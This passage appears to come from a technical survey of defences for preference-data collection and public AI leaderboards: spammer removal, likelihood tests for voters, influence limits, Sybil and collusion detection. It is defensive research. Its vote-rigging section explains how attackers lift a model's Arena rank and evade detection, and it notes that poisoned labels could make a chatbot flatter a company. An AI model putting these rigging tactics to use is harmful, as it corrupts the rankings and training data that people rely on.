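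|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 164 | 91.9% | 92.1% | 92.5% | 3 |
| Which event came first? | 76 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 94.4% | 5 |
| Is the document relevant? (first set) | 68 | 74.3% | 75.4% | 80.5% | 2 |
| Is the document relevant? (second set) | 386 | 64.2% | 64.2% | 67.8% | 10 |
| Is the tweet positive or negative? | 66 | 69.6% | 69.8% | 73.3% | 1 |

The soft penalty made little difference to majority voting, even though most of the proofs about ordinary spammers concern the soft penalty. The hard penalty raised accuracy by about three percentage points on average, and most of the gain came from the harder datasets. The 2017 paper reports a larger improvement of 9.8%, averaged across six ways of combining labels. Much of this comes from one method that assumes everyone does the same amount of work and performs badly on real data where they don't. That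 method improved by 30.2%, compared with 3.4% for EM.

These gains are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried removing between one and ten people and used the true answers to pick the best result. Across all the removal counts they tried, the hard penalty matched or improved the original accuracy in 70% of cases and reduced it in the rest.

A collector cannot use agreement to decide when to stop removing annotators. Hovy and colleagues point out that removing the person who disagrees most always raises agreement among the rest, until only one annotator is left. A better rule is to stop when the remaining annotators' combined answers to gold questions no longer improve.

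Some of the workers removed had clearly been spamming, such as those who gave the same label to more than 95% of their items. Others, including four in the tweet dataset, were accurate on one kind of item and inaccurate on the other. Jagabathula and colleagues suggest that these workers may have had a different idea of what makes a tweet positive. In preference data, a worker like this could be an honest annotator with a minority view.

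In simulations with 100 annotators, about 30 of them bad, 70% to 94% of the people removed were either bad annotators or honest ones who were less than 85% accurate. The rest, up to 30%, were good annotators removed by mistake.

Removal can also throw away useful information. In the 2014 simulations, some workers did a lot of work and got every answer wrong. EM had learned to reverse their labels, so removing 15 people increased its errors by 49%. A collector who is sure that workers are sabotaging the data this consistently would do better to keep their labels and let the model invert them.

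### Testing voters on a public leaderboard

A voting site has to compare how users choose between models, since they rarely see the same responses. The test proposed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* does this in four steps:

1. From past votes, estimate the probability that an honest user would cast each vote.
2. Multiply the probabilities of all the user's votes to get L, and compute T = −2 ln L. Unusual votes make T larger.
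3. Simulate many honest users who vote on the same match-ups, and compute T for each.
4. Find p, the share of simulated users whose T is at least as large as the real user's. Flag the user if p is below 0.01.

Suppose that in every match-up a user sees, 73% of honest people prefer the stronger model. A typical honest user who votes ten times picks the weaker model about three times, which gives T = 12.3. Someone who picks it seven times has T = 20.2. The test flags this user, because only about 0.6% of honest users would pick the weaker model that often or more. It does not flag someone who picks it six times, since 2.9% of honest users would do so at least six times.

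The test needs several votes per person. With three votes, even someone who picks the weaker model every time has p = 0.02 and passes, so on match-ups like these the test could not flag many Arena visitors, however they voted.

At a threshold of 0.01, the test wrongly flags up to about 1% of honest users, or 1,000 out of 100,000. If the site also has 100 attackers and the test catches them all, as many as ten of every eleven flagged users are honest. Retesting users after each new vote would flag even more honest users.

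The 1% figure also depends on the assumption that all honest users share the same tastes. An honest user might prefer the weaker model half the time, perhaps because they like short answers and the leading models write long ones. The test would have a 17% chance of flagging this user after ten votes and an 84% chance after 50. A flag should therefore probably lead to a closer look or a lower weight, not an automatic ban.

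### Attackers who follow the ranking

The researchers tried the test on attackers who always vote for their own model when it appears and vote on other pairs to look normal. Attackers who voted at random on those other pairs were easy to identify, since honest users prefer the better models, but attackers who voted according to the public ranking escaped detection easily.

To catch the second group, the site can add random noise to the ratings it publishes and keep the true ones private. An attacker who copies the published ranking will then vote differently from honest users, who judge the responses. The site has both sets of ratings, so it can compare how likely a user's votes are under each. This comparison is more powerful than checking only whether the votes are unusual.

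For example, suppose model X really beats model Y 60% of the time, but the published scores imply 45%. An attacker who copies the published scores is then 0.55/0.40, or about 1.4, times as likely as an honest user to vote for Y, and 0.75 times as likely to vote for X. On pairs like this, the evidence against such an attacker reaches 100 to 1 after about 100 votes on average. If the errors in the published scores were larger, fewer votes would be needed.

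In the experiments, more noise improved detection but also moved models further from their true ranks, which is a problem for a site whose main product is an accurate ranking. The method also depends on attackers trusting the published scores. They could instead use a copy of the leaderboard from before the noise was added, or read the responses and vote honestly whenever their own model isn't involved.

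### Rigging that survives the defences

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested several defences against a more efficient attack. The Bradley-Terry model fits all scores together, so a vote between two rivals can still help the attacker's model, for instance by lowering the score of a rival ranked just above it. An attacker who recognises every model can therefore use every pair. In simulations on about 1.7 million past Arena votes, 20,000 votes cast this way raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker acted only on pairs that included the model.

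One defence suspends users who make the same choice many times in a row, such as always abstaining when their own model is absent. Even with a threshold of 100 identical choices, it removed 80% of the gain from that attack. Attackers can avoid suspension by varying their choices.

The likelihood test did well against random voting and against one version of the new attack. But when attackers using that version made about a fifth of their votes look normal, the detection rate fell to 20%, and they lost less than 15% of their gain in rank. A second version, which needs only the public scores, was hard to detect even when attackers didn't disguise their votes.

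Min and colleagues also tried filtering individual votes to counter attackers who spread their votes over many accounts. The filter discards any new vote against a model whose expected chance of winning is above a threshold. The table shows how many places the attacker's model still gained.

| Threshold | Attacker has all past votes | Attacker has only public scores |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9 |
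| 80% | 8 | 9 |
| 70% | 6 | 7 |

Filtering reduced the rigging but did not stop it, and the strictest setting would badly distort the results of honest voting. If people prefer one model to another 73% of the time, a threshold of 70% discards every new vote for the weaker model. Every new vote counted then goes to the stronger model, so its lead grows even though people's preferences have not changed.

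The filter also does nothing when two models are within about 147 points of each other, the lead that corresponds to a 70% chance of winning on Arena's scale. Every vote between such models passes, including hostile ones. The leading models are usually much closer than that, so the filter would offer little protection for first place.

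## Capping the influence of accounts that may be hostile

Detection methods struggle against attackers who behave normally until they attack. A collector can instead accept that some accounts are hostile and, without identifying them, limit how far any set of them can move the result. Rate limits are the simplest way to do this. Researchers have also found subtler limits, most with proofs that hold whatever the attackers do.

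### The majority barrier

*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) studies how to rank objects from pairwise votes when some voters are hostile. It assumes that honest voters all follow the same Bradley-Terry model, while hostile voters can coordinate and know the true scores, the honest votes and the ranking method.

Rank Centrality, a standard ranking method, can fail when some voters are hostile. It uses a random walk that moves from model to model, more often towards models that beat the current one, and scores each model by the share of time the walk spends there. Datar and colleagues prove that if a fixed share of voters is hostile, the error can stay large however many models and votes there are. Attackers can cause this by always voting for the weaker model.

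Byzantine Spectral Ranking compares many votes from each person at once. Computer scientists use "Byzantine" for participants who may do anything. Suppose 100 randomly chosen people each compare model X with the same eight rivals, and honest people choose X 73% of the time. The median person votes for X six times. The method flags people whose totals are far from the median, which in the experiments meant more than 1 + √8, or about 3.8 votes. Ten attackers who never vote for X are six votes below the median, so the method flags all of them, along with about 0.6% of the honest voters. If it flags at least five people in 100, it discards their votes on this group of rivals.

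An attacker could avoid this check by choosing X over four rivals and voting against X in the other four comparisons, which gives a total of four and looks ordinary. The method therefore repeats the check with all 256 combinations of plus and minus signs on the eight votes. With plus signs on the four votes for X and minus signs on the rest, this attacker scores four, while the median score is about zero.

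Some hostile votes remain, but they are too similar to honest ones to distort the ranking much. If hostile voters are a minority, the ranking error shrinks towards zero as the number of objects grows.

No method can reliably identify the best model once hostile voters make up half of the total. If 50 people vote as if X were the best model and 50 as if Y were, the votes are the same whichever group is hostile, so no method can have a better than even chance of being right in both cases. Collecting more votes from the same people doesn't help.

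In experiments with 200 objects and 100 votes per pair, Rank Centrality's ranking was close to random when about 30% of voters always chose the weaker object. The new method did better against all four attacks tested. Its error was about half that of Rank Centrality even under the most damaging attack, in which attackers voted according to an arbitrary fixed order. The new method also usually had a lower error on a dataset of 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, with simulated attackers added. The order of the sushi improved only slightly, because five of the kinds were about equally popular.

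The proof does not cover these experiments because they used stricter thresholds than it does. The proof's thresholds are so cautious that they would not flag anyone until there were more than 10^21 objects. Ranking 200 models with this method would also take about a million votes, and the collector would have to choose which models each person compares. A vendor could do this for a few models, but a voting site can't reasonably ask someone who casts three or four votes to compare one model with eight others.

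The method also treats people with different tastes as hostile. If ten of the 100 people sincerely prefer the rivals and choose X only 27% of the time, each has a 63% chance of being more than 3.8 votes from the median. The method would then usually discard most of their votes on this group.

### How trusted labels help

A collector can get past the majority barrier by making some of the judgments itself. In Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, a crowd of raters gives items scores between 0 and 1, and a manager wants to select the best share β of the items. At least a share α of the raters is reliable, and α can be well below half. The others may do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. The method has five steps:

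1. Give each rater a random selection of items to score.
2. Estimate which items each rater would put in the top share β, including items they never saw. An algorithm fills the gaps by assuming that the full table of raters and items contains only a few distinct patterns.
3. Once all the raters have finished, have the manager score a random sample of items. Attackers then cannot adapt to the manager's scores.
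4. Compare each rater's estimated list with the manager's scores, and keep the share α of raters who match best.
5. Average their lists and turn the result into a definite set of items.

Reliable raters broadly agree, so their lists form one large cluster. If α, their share of the crowd, is 20%, at most five separate clusters can be that large, however large the crowd is, so the manager only has to find out which of them comes from the reliable raters.

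Suppose honest annotators match the manager on 90% of items and form one of five equal clusters, while the other four consist of fake accounts whose answers match half the time. After 30 checks, the honest cluster averages 27 matches. Each fake cluster has a 0.8% chance of reaching 22 matches, and the honest one has a 0.2% chance of falling short. Thirty checks would be just as informative for a crowd of a million people as for a crowd of 1,000.

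Let ε be the accuracy the manager wants, measured as a shortfall in the average quality of the selected items. Up to constants, the guarantee then requires

manager's checks = log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²)

ratings per rater = 1 / (βα³ε⁴)

If there are about as many raters as items, neither formula depends on the size of the crowd. With α = β = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, they give about 2,800 checks by the manager and 6.25 million ratings per rater, which is more than anyone could collect. Steinhardt and colleagues think the second formula can probably be improved, and hope for one that would give about 800 ratings per rater. The number of manager checks is already close to the minimum for any method.

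The guarantee covers only the average quality of the selected items. If each item is either good or bad, a shortfall of 0.1 allows 100 bad items in a selection of 1,000, and all 100 could be flattering responses about one company's products. A collector could run the method separately on each sensitive topic, but each topic would need its own manager checks.

Reliable raters also have to make independent errors and roughly share the manager's ranking. They can be harsher or noisier than the manager, but when the manager thinks one item is much better than another, they have to agree on average. An honest annotator with minority preferences therefore counts as unreliable, which is a problem if the developer wants to know what the public likes.

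### Influence that has to be earned

A collector that checks some labels during collection can adjust each annotator's influence after every check. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes such a method, the influence limiter, which they designed for sites that recommend things like books and films.

The site predicts how much a person will like an item. Other users' ratings arrive one at a time, and each shifts the prediction. When the person rates the item, the site calculates whether each earlier rating made the prediction better or worse, and updates that rater's balance. The limiter then restricts the rater's next rating so that the harm it can do does not exceed the balance. A new account starts with a balance of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the site wants to withstand and c is the total damage it will accept.

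For preference data, the prediction could be the probability that the collector would choose response A. Suppose c = 1 and n = 10, so each new annotator starts with a balance of 0.1. In this simplified version, every prediction starts at 50%, and a label with full influence would raise the probability of the response the annotator chose to 80%. An annotator with a balance of 0.1 can raise it only a tenth of the way, to 53%. The error is the squared difference between this probability and the collector's answer, which counts as 1 if the collector chooses the same response as the annotator and 0 if not.

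| Round | Collector agrees? | Balance before | Prediction for the chosen response | Error without the label | Error with the label | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.100 | 53.0% | 0.250 | 0.221 | 0.129 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.129 | 53.9% | 0.250 | 0.213 | 0.166 |
| 3 | No | 0.166 | 55.0% | 0.250 | 0.302 | 0.114 |

In the first round, the label reduces the error by 0.029, so the balance rises by that amount. The mistake in the third round lowers the balance by more than either correct answer raised it, but the annotator still has slightly more influence than at the start.

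An account that gives the wrong answer in all three rounds drops from 0.1 to 0.069, then 0.048, then 0.033. By then it has done 0.067 of damage, and it can never do more than 0.1 in total. Ten such accounts together can't do more than 1, the limit the collector chose. A rater who wants the most influence does best by rating honestly.

To use these balances in training, the collector could multiply each label's penalty in the reward model by the annotator's influence. One trusted label can update the balance of everyone who judged that pair. But if the collector reuses the same pairs, they can leak just as gold questions can.

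The limiter is weaker against targeted attackers because it limits only the net damage across all items. As with agreement scores, an attacker can build up a high reputation on ordinary prompts and then use it up on prompts about one company's products. The predictions would be no worse overall, but the chatbot might still learn to flatter the company. Resnick and Sami also note that they measure only a rating's immediate effect on a prediction, so an attacker might do further harm by misleading later predictions.

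The limiter also does not suit sites where people vote only a few times. For it to withstand 4,120 fake accounts with c = 1, each newcomer would have to start with an influence of about 0.00024. Three correct votes would raise that to only about 0.0005, so nearly all honest votes would have almost no effect.

### Trust only for votes that helped

An attacker can also gain trust easily by voting for items that everyone already likes. Giving more credit to early voters doesn't solve this, because fake accounts can vote early too. In *DSybil*, Yu, Shi and colleagues describe a recommendation system that gives no credit for correct votes it did not need.

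DSybil keeps a separate record of trust for each user. Suppose Alice wants an interesting news story. If the people who voted for a story have a combined trust of at least 1, DSybil can recommend it on their word. If no story has that much support, it picks one at random. After Alice has read the story, there are three possibilities:

- If the story was good and lacked enough trusted support, voters with no trust share 0.5 between them, and then every voter's trust doubles.
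- If it was good and already had enough trusted support, nothing changes.
- If it was bad, every voter's trust is halved.

Suppose five new voters back a good story. Each gets a trust score of 0.1, which doubles to 0.2. One of them, Bob, then finds three more good stories that nobody else has voted for, and his trust rises to 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6. His vote alone is now enough for a recommendation. He gains nothing from further correct votes, but each vote for a bad story halves his trust.

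If ten billion fake accounts had also voted for the first story, Bob's share would have been tiny, and he would have needed 34 more finds instead of three. The number of bad recommendations therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of fake voters per story. The number of bad recommendations also depends on how many honest people with Alice's taste it takes to cover most of the good stories. Usually only a few such people are needed, because a few enthusiasts vote on a great many stories.

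Yu and colleagues tested DSybil on a year of data from Digg, a site where people vote for news stories. About 12% of DSybil's recommendations were bad, even when each story had up to ten billion fake voters and an average of only 1,239 honest ones. For a user who had already used the system for a month before the attack, the figure was about 4%. The site could also make such an attack harder by requiring each account to solve a one-minute computing puzzle every week. One computer could then support about 10,000 accounts, so an attacker with ten billion accounts would need a million computers.

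In some paid workforces, as on Digg, a few people do much of the work. But DSybil relies on several people voting on the same items, which is rare in preference data. It is also designed to find a user only some of the good stories, whereas a data collector usually needs a reliable label for every comparison.

### Groups with incompatible tastes

*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) gives a guarantee that covers people with different tastes. Users repeatedly choose whether to try a resource, such as a film or a restaurant, and receive a payoff between −1 and 1 each time they do. The protocol pools these experiences to decide who should try what, and it works even when most users are malicious.

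The guarantee is that any group of honest users does, on average, nearly as well as if its members had known from the start which resources suited them and used only those. It holds for every group at the same time, so people who like blunt emails and people who like polite ones could both do well without either having to outvote the other.

The protocol, as described in an earlier version (Christiano, 2014), keeps a table with the probability of approving each possible interaction, and every entry starts at 1. After each outcome, a learning algorithm slightly raises the probabilities within groups whose members seem to benefit from each other, and slightly lowers those between such a group and outsiders. The algorithm adjusts the existing table instead of calculating a new one each time, which lets the guarantee cover every group at once.

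After k interactions per participant, each dishonest participant has caused the honest ones a total loss of at most about k^(2/3), ignoring constants. No protocol can guarantee a loss below about k^(1/2). With k = 1,000, these bounds are about 100 and 32.

The guarantee takes longer to become useful for a small group. If the group is a share α of all participants, the possible loss per member after k interactions each is about k^(2/3)/α. After 1,000 interactions each, this is 200 for a group that makes up half of the participants, or 0.2 per interaction. For a group of one in ten, it is 1,000, or 1 per interaction, which could cancel everything its members might have gained. After 8,000 interactions each, the smaller group's possible loss falls to 0.5 per interaction.

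The protocol only approves or refuses interactions that somebody else proposes, and it handles them one at a time. It also assumes that honest users follow the rules, without ensuring that doing so is in their interest.

A guarantee like this could benefit a chatbot that learns each user's preferences separately, but not a single reward model for everyone. A single model has to give each response one score, so when the two groups want opposite things, at least one will be disappointed.

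| Method | What the collector needs | Can attackers be the majority? | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantine Spectral Ranking | Many comparisons of the same model by each voter | No | One ranking |
| Steinhardt and colleagues' method | Random assignment and a sample of trusted labels | Yes | One set of good items |
| Influence limiter | A trusted answer to each prediction it learns from | Yes, up to a chosen number of accounts | Predictions for one person or organisation |
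| DSybil | A user's feedback and like-minded voters | Yes, up to a limit per item | Recommendations for one user |
| Christiano's protocol | Each user's own payoffs | Yes | Separate decisions for each user |

Every method in the table that can withstand a hostile majority requires someone to judge the results. A vendor can arrange this because it can assign work at random, keep long records and pay experts for trusted labels. But a public leaderboard exists to find out what visitors like and has no trusted answer to compare their votes with, so it still depends on honest voters outnumbering fake ones. This makes the price of an account especially important.

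All these methods also depend on honest annotators not making the same mistakes, so they are vulnerable if many annotators copy answers from the same chatbot.

### What resistance costs honest annotators

Limiting the influence of new accounts also limits honest newcomers. Resnick and Sami prove that limiting the total damage from n fake accounts to c requires discarding, in the worst case, an amount of information from each honest rater proportional to log(n/c). The influence limiter loses more than this by at most a constant factor, so a better algorithm could improve on it only by that factor.

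The number of labels needed to screen each account grows with the logarithm of the number of fake accounts, because some fake accounts will guess correctly by chance. If 1,000 fake accounts guess at random between two responses, about one will get the first ten right. With a million accounts, about one will get the first 20 right. To keep out all the guessers, a collector therefore needs a longer record from everyone, including honest annotators, but only about ten labels longer for each thousandfold increase in fake accounts.

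Preparing for more fake accounts delays honest annotators longer if they make mistakes. In the simplified limiter above, an annotator who agrees with the collector 80% of the time typically needs about 47 checked labels to reach half of full influence when the collector prepares for 1,000 fake accounts, and about 97 when the collector prepares for a million. At five minutes per comparison, the extra labels would take a full-time annotator about four hours, but a casual voter would never complete that many.

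A defence against an unlimited number of fake accounts would have to discard everything honest raters contribute, which would make it useless. DSybil avoids this only by assuming that the number of fake voters per item is limited and that there is a small group of active, like-minded honest users.

Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, found a similar trade-off in simulations with synthetic data. The proposed system scores each author by the weakest of several signals, so boosting only one doesn't help. Networks of fake identities lost rank once their attacks grew beyond a small size, but the ranks of honest accounts also matched the quality of their work less closely.

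### Annotators who exaggerate

Even real people with one account each can distort the result if they care about it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who misreport their preferences to get a chatbot they like better. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting.

In one of their examples, Lena cares only about warmth and Tom cares only about brevity. Response A scores 0.5 on both. Response B scores 0.75 on warmth and 0 on brevity. If both people are honest, A is worth 0.5 to each of them, a total of 1, while B is worth 0.75 to Lena and nothing to Tom. A method that maximises the total therefore chooses A. But if Lena pretends to dislike brevity as much as Tom likes it, their reported views on brevity cancel out, so the method compares only warmth and chooses B. Lena gains 0.25 and Tom loses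 0.5.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under one existing method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single strategic annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. The annotator does this by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about. The proof does not show how often annotators do this.

Any fully strategyproof method can also end up with only 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, where k is the number of annotators. With 100 annotators, that is 1%. This follows from a classic voting theorem, according to which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options. Following one person is terrible if everyone else disagrees with them, and choosing between two fixed options is terrible if both are bad.

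The researchers therefore settle for a method that is approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much weight each annotator gives to each feature of a response, and takes the median weight instead of the average. Suppose five annotators give brevity weights of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. The average is 0.48 and the median is 0.5. If the first annotator claims a weight of −1, the average falls to 0.28, but the median stays at 0.5. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method considers a range of plausible medians and chooses the chatbot behaviour with the best worst-case result across that range.

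With enough annotators and enough labels from each, the result approaches the best possible one. However, the proof assumes that preferences are a weighted sum of known features and that the chatbot can vary each feature independently. Real reward models are large neural networks with no list of known features, and features like detail and brevity conflict. The guarantee also requires a lot of data. With ten features and 100 annotators, it would take about ten million labels per annotator, ignoring constants, to bring the error bound's term for estimating people's weights below 0.1.

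Annotators are probably more likely to act strategically on a panel of people with a stake in the chatbot than in a paid workforce, where most people presumably care more about their wages. The median also protects only against individual accounts, since someone who controls three of the five can set it to any value.

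## Finding annotators who act together

Annotators who coordinate their answers can raise their own agreement scores and lower everyone else's. *Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two honest workers, three Sybil accounts and eight questions, each answered by three workers. One honest worker gets all six of their questions right but matches the majority on only two, because the Sybil accounts outvote them on the other four. One of the Sybil accounts gets only two of its six questions right but matches the majority every time. Removing the worker with the lowest agreement would therefore remove an honest worker.

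### Three kinds of group

One person may run many accounts and submit much the same answers from each. In other groups, one member does the work and the rest copy it to get paid. KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen (2014), in *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing*, call this non-adversarial collusion because the copiers don't care what the results are, though they can still distort them. A third kind of group coordinates to push a view. In 2004, for example, Amazon's Canadian site accidentally revealed who had written thousands of anonymous book reviews, and many came from the book authors' family and friends, or from competitors (Song, Liu and Zhang, 2021, *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*).

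Annotators who copy each other match on nearly everything, but those who push a view may match only on the topics or models they target. To find them, the collector would have to test each topic or model separately.

The right response also depends on the kind of group. A collector can delete a set of Sybil accounts, but a group of copiers contains one real set of judgments that is worth keeping. Real people who push a view are the hardest case, because their labels can look like those of honest people who share a taste.

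### Shared unusual answers

Agreement between two annotators on an easy comparison is very weak evidence that they are working together, because almost everyone gives that answer. Agreement on an answer that few others gave is much stronger evidence.

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 comparisons, and each departs from the majority on 20. If their departures are independent and equally likely on every comparison, they should share about 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. The chance of sharing 15 or more is about one in 1.4 billion, so sharing 15 would be very strong evidence against independence.

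That calculation is for one pair chosen in advance. Among 1,000 accounts there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, so a cut-off of p = 0.001 can flag up to about 500 pairs on average even if nobody colludes. The expected number here is about 320, because departures are whole numbers and the lowest cut-off that satisfies p = 0.001 is ten shared departures. Raising the cut-off to 14 shared departures reduces the chance of flagging any innocent pair to about 1%.

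Departures are rarely spread evenly, because people disagree more on close comparisons. Suppose everyone makes all 20 of their departures on the same 40 contested comparisons out of 100. Two strangers would then share ten departures on average.

| Cut-off (shared departures) | Innocent pairs flagged if departures are spread evenly | Innocent pairs flagged if all fall on 40 contested comparisons |
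|---|---|---|
| 10 | 320 | 310,000 |
| 12 | 4 | 86,000 |
| 15 | 0.0004 | 960 |
| 18 | Practically none | 0.1 |

To correct for this, a collector can calculate the expected overlap one comparison at a time. If a share d of annotators departs from the majority on a comparison, two independent annotators both depart with probability d². Summing d² over all comparisons gives an expected overlap of 4 in the first case and 10 in the second. The correction accounts for difficulty but not shared taste, since people who like blunt emails will depart from the majority on the same comparisons even if they work independently.

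Looking for groups instead of pairs also helps. A ring of ten accounts produces 45 suspicious pairs among the same ten accounts, whereas innocent pairs that get flagged are mostly scattered. If the 320 innocent pairs flagged in the evenly spread case fell at random, the chance of finding three accounts all flagged with each other would be below 5%. Honest people with a shared taste would still form such clusters.

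The test needs many shared comparisons. If two annotators have only ten in common and each departs twice, they will depart on the same two by chance one time in 45.

### Copy detection

Database researchers met a similar problem when they combined facts from websites that copy each other. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives an example in which five sources list the employers of five researchers. Only one source is right about all five. Two of the others copy from a third, with a few changes, and a majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong.

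Their method starts with the odds that a given pair of sources is copying and updates them item by item. Let ε be the chance that an independent source is wrong, n the number of possible wrong answers, and c the share of a copier's answers that it copied. Each item multiplies the odds by one of these factors:

- c × n/ε + 1 − c, if both sources give the same wrong answer
- 1 + c × ε/(1 − ε), if both give the right answer
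- 1 − c, if they give different answers

With ε = 0.2, c = 0.8 and ten possible wrong answers (n = 10), a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 40, and a shared right answer by only 1.2. A comparison has one "wrong" answer, the less popular response, so n = 1 and the factor when two annotators both choose it falls to 4.2. Copying is therefore harder to detect in comparisons than in factual questions, and a collector needs more comparisons to detect it.

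The two annotators who share 15 departures also agree with the majority together on 75 comparisons and disagree with each other on ten. Multiplying the factors gives about 200 million to one in favour of copying. If only one pair in 10,000 is copying, the odds are still about 20,000 to one. Assuming a low rate of copying guards against false alarms, as a stricter cut-off would.

But if the departures all fall on 40 contested comparisons, where half the annotators depart, each match multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.8. The same 15 shared departures then favour copying by only about five to one, and the pair is almost certainly innocent.

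Counting shared mistakes requires the right answers, which are hard to find without knowing who copied, so Dong and colleagues alternate between estimating the answers and estimating who copied, much as Dawid-Skene alternates between answers and error rates. They give a suspected copier's answers less weight but don't discard them all, because copiers may do some work of their own. In the example, allowing for copying corrects two of the three mistakes, and weighting sources by accuracy as well corrects the third. Weighting by accuracy alone would make the results worse, since one of the copiers and the source it copied would look the most accurate.

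*Incentivizing the Workers for Truth Discovery in Crowdsourcing with Copiers* (Jiang, Niu and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to crowd workers and uses each worker's accuracy to estimate who copied from whom. If the collector records submission times, they are a simpler clue, because a copy is submitted after the original.

### Tests on groups that confessed

KhudaBukhsh and colleagues had a rare dataset in which colluders had confessed. An online retailer had asked 123 people to rate 20 products from 1 to 10, and about 30% later admitted colluding, in roughly six groups of two to 11 people. Most of them had changed a few ratings to hide the copying.

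The method subtracts each product's average from its ratings, then calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of raters. The similarity is 1 when two raters depart from the averages in the same pattern and about 0 when their departures are unrelated. The researchers flagged pairs above 0.85.

Subtracting each question's average answer gives unusual answers more weight. If 90% of annotators choose A, and the collector records A as 1 and B as 0, two people who both choose A add 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the similarity calculation, while two who both choose B add 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In the evenly spread example, the pair with 15 shared departures has a similarity of about 0.69, so a threshold of 0.85 would miss it. The pair would have to share at least 18 of their 20 departures to reach that threshold.

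On the retailer's data, the method caught about 95% of the colluders. About one in seven of the people it flagged had not admitted to copying, which means a false rejection rate of about 7%, or less if some of them had copied. The researchers then counted each group as one rater with the average of its members' ratings. This reduced the median shift in a product's average rating caused by collusion from 5.3% to 0.7%, and the largest shift from 18% to 2.9%.

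This works well when everyone rates the same items. In simulations, accuracy reached 99% once each person had rated 25 or more items. The researchers expect colluders to respond by adding a few ratings that differ greatly from the ones they copied.

Song and colleagues built a fuller statistical model for tasks where people choose a label. It estimates the right answers, each worker's accuracy, and the probability that each pair of workers colludes on a given task. It can therefore represent workers who collude only some of the time, or with different partners on different tasks. A penalty keeps most of the pairwise probabilities at zero unless the evidence is strong.

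In one simulation, five of ten workers always gave the same random answer as each other, while the other five worked independently and were right 70% of the time. Majority voting and Dawid-Skene were right only about half the time. The new model was right more than 80% of the time when there were many tasks. It still failed at the majority barrier, when half of the workers always colluded on the wrong answer.

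On real data, the number of pairs flagged depended heavily on how the model described independent workers. For one set of bird photographs with 741 pairs of workers, the model flagged 446 pairs under one description, 305 under another and none under a third. The third description also gave the most accurate answers, so the pairs flagged under the other two had probably made ordinary shared errors rather than colluded. A collector should be very reluctant to ban anyone based on a single version of such a model.

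### Testing clusters with gold questions

Yuan and colleagues use similarity only to form groups, then check the groups with gold questions. If two workers have n questions in common, their similarity is

S = (2 / (1 + 1.3^(−n)) − 1) × (share answered alike − share answered differently)

The first factor measures how reliable the match is. It is 0.13 for one shared question, 0.37 for three and 0.86 for ten, so two people who agree on a single question don't look like close partners.

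The rest of the method has four steps:

1. Treat each worker as a separate group.
2. Merge the two groups with the highest average similarity between their members, and repeat until no pair of groups exceeds a threshold. With two possible answers, the threshold is 0.10.
3. Spread ten gold questions among the workers. A group gets a question right if more of its members answer correctly than incorrectly.
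4. Flag groups that get fewer than about 70% right, but leave workers with fewer than five answers undecided.

Testing accounts as a group takes far fewer answers to gold questions than testing them individually. Screening 50 accounts individually, at 13 gold questions each, takes 650 answers. If the 50 accounts form one group, the collector can ask each account a single gold question and get 50 answers, five to each of ten questions.

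An online version assigns new workers to groups. For each question a new worker answers, every existing group gains a point if more of its members agreed with the worker than disagreed, and loses a point if fewer did. After five questions, the worker joins the group with the most points, or starts a new group if every total is negative. No group can gain more than one point per question, so larger groups have no advantage.

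In the main simulations, 60 of 100 workers were Sybil accounts that chose the same answer about 90% of the time. Questions with two options, like comparisons, were the hardest. The method caught 83% of the Sybil accounts, and removing the accounts it flagged raised the accuracy of the final answers from 51% to 85%. But 16% of the flagged accounts were honest, so the method wrongly rejected about 24% of the 40 honest workers. It also worked less well when only a tenth of the workers were Sybil accounts, because those accounts seldom answered the same questions.

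Yuan and colleagues also found a real attack in a two-option task on a Chinese platform. After 300 answers from ten workers, the method flagged seven accounts. Six were Sybils that shared a bank account, and the seventh belonged to one of the four honest workers. The method then classified two newcomers correctly after six questions each.

These results are for questions with one right answer, on which honest workers usually agree. On pairs like the boiler emails, two honest annotators agree only 61% of the time. With three comparisons in common, their average similarity is 0.08, too low to merge them, and with ten it is 0.18. Anyone collecting preferences would therefore need annotators to share more comparisons, and should choose gold questions that don't depend on taste, because a bad answer key would now remove a whole group at once.

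### Payments, devices and timing

A check of payment details would have found the six accounts on the Chinese platform before they answered anything. Devices, IP addresses and work times can also link accounts. Accounts that one person operates by hand may never be active at the same time, whereas automated accounts may all start and stop together.

Each of these links has innocent explanations. Families share computers, and people in the same country work at similar hours. Attackers can also hide some links, for example by spreading their accounts over more IP addresses.

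These links are probably most useful for choosing which pairs to test. If shared devices or bank accounts connect 200 of the 499,500 pairs, testing only those 200 at a cut-off of p = 0.001 would flag 0.2 innocent pairs on average, compared with about 500 if every pair were tested. The collector can then use a fairly sensitive test without wrongly accusing hundreds of people.

### Keeping groups off the same comparisons

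Random assignment prevents most collusion before anyone has to detect it. If a platform has 1,000 annotators and randomly assigns five to label each comparison, a colluding group of 20 will have a majority on only about one comparison in 15,000. If annotators could choose their own work, any three members of the group could form a majority on the comparisons they chose.

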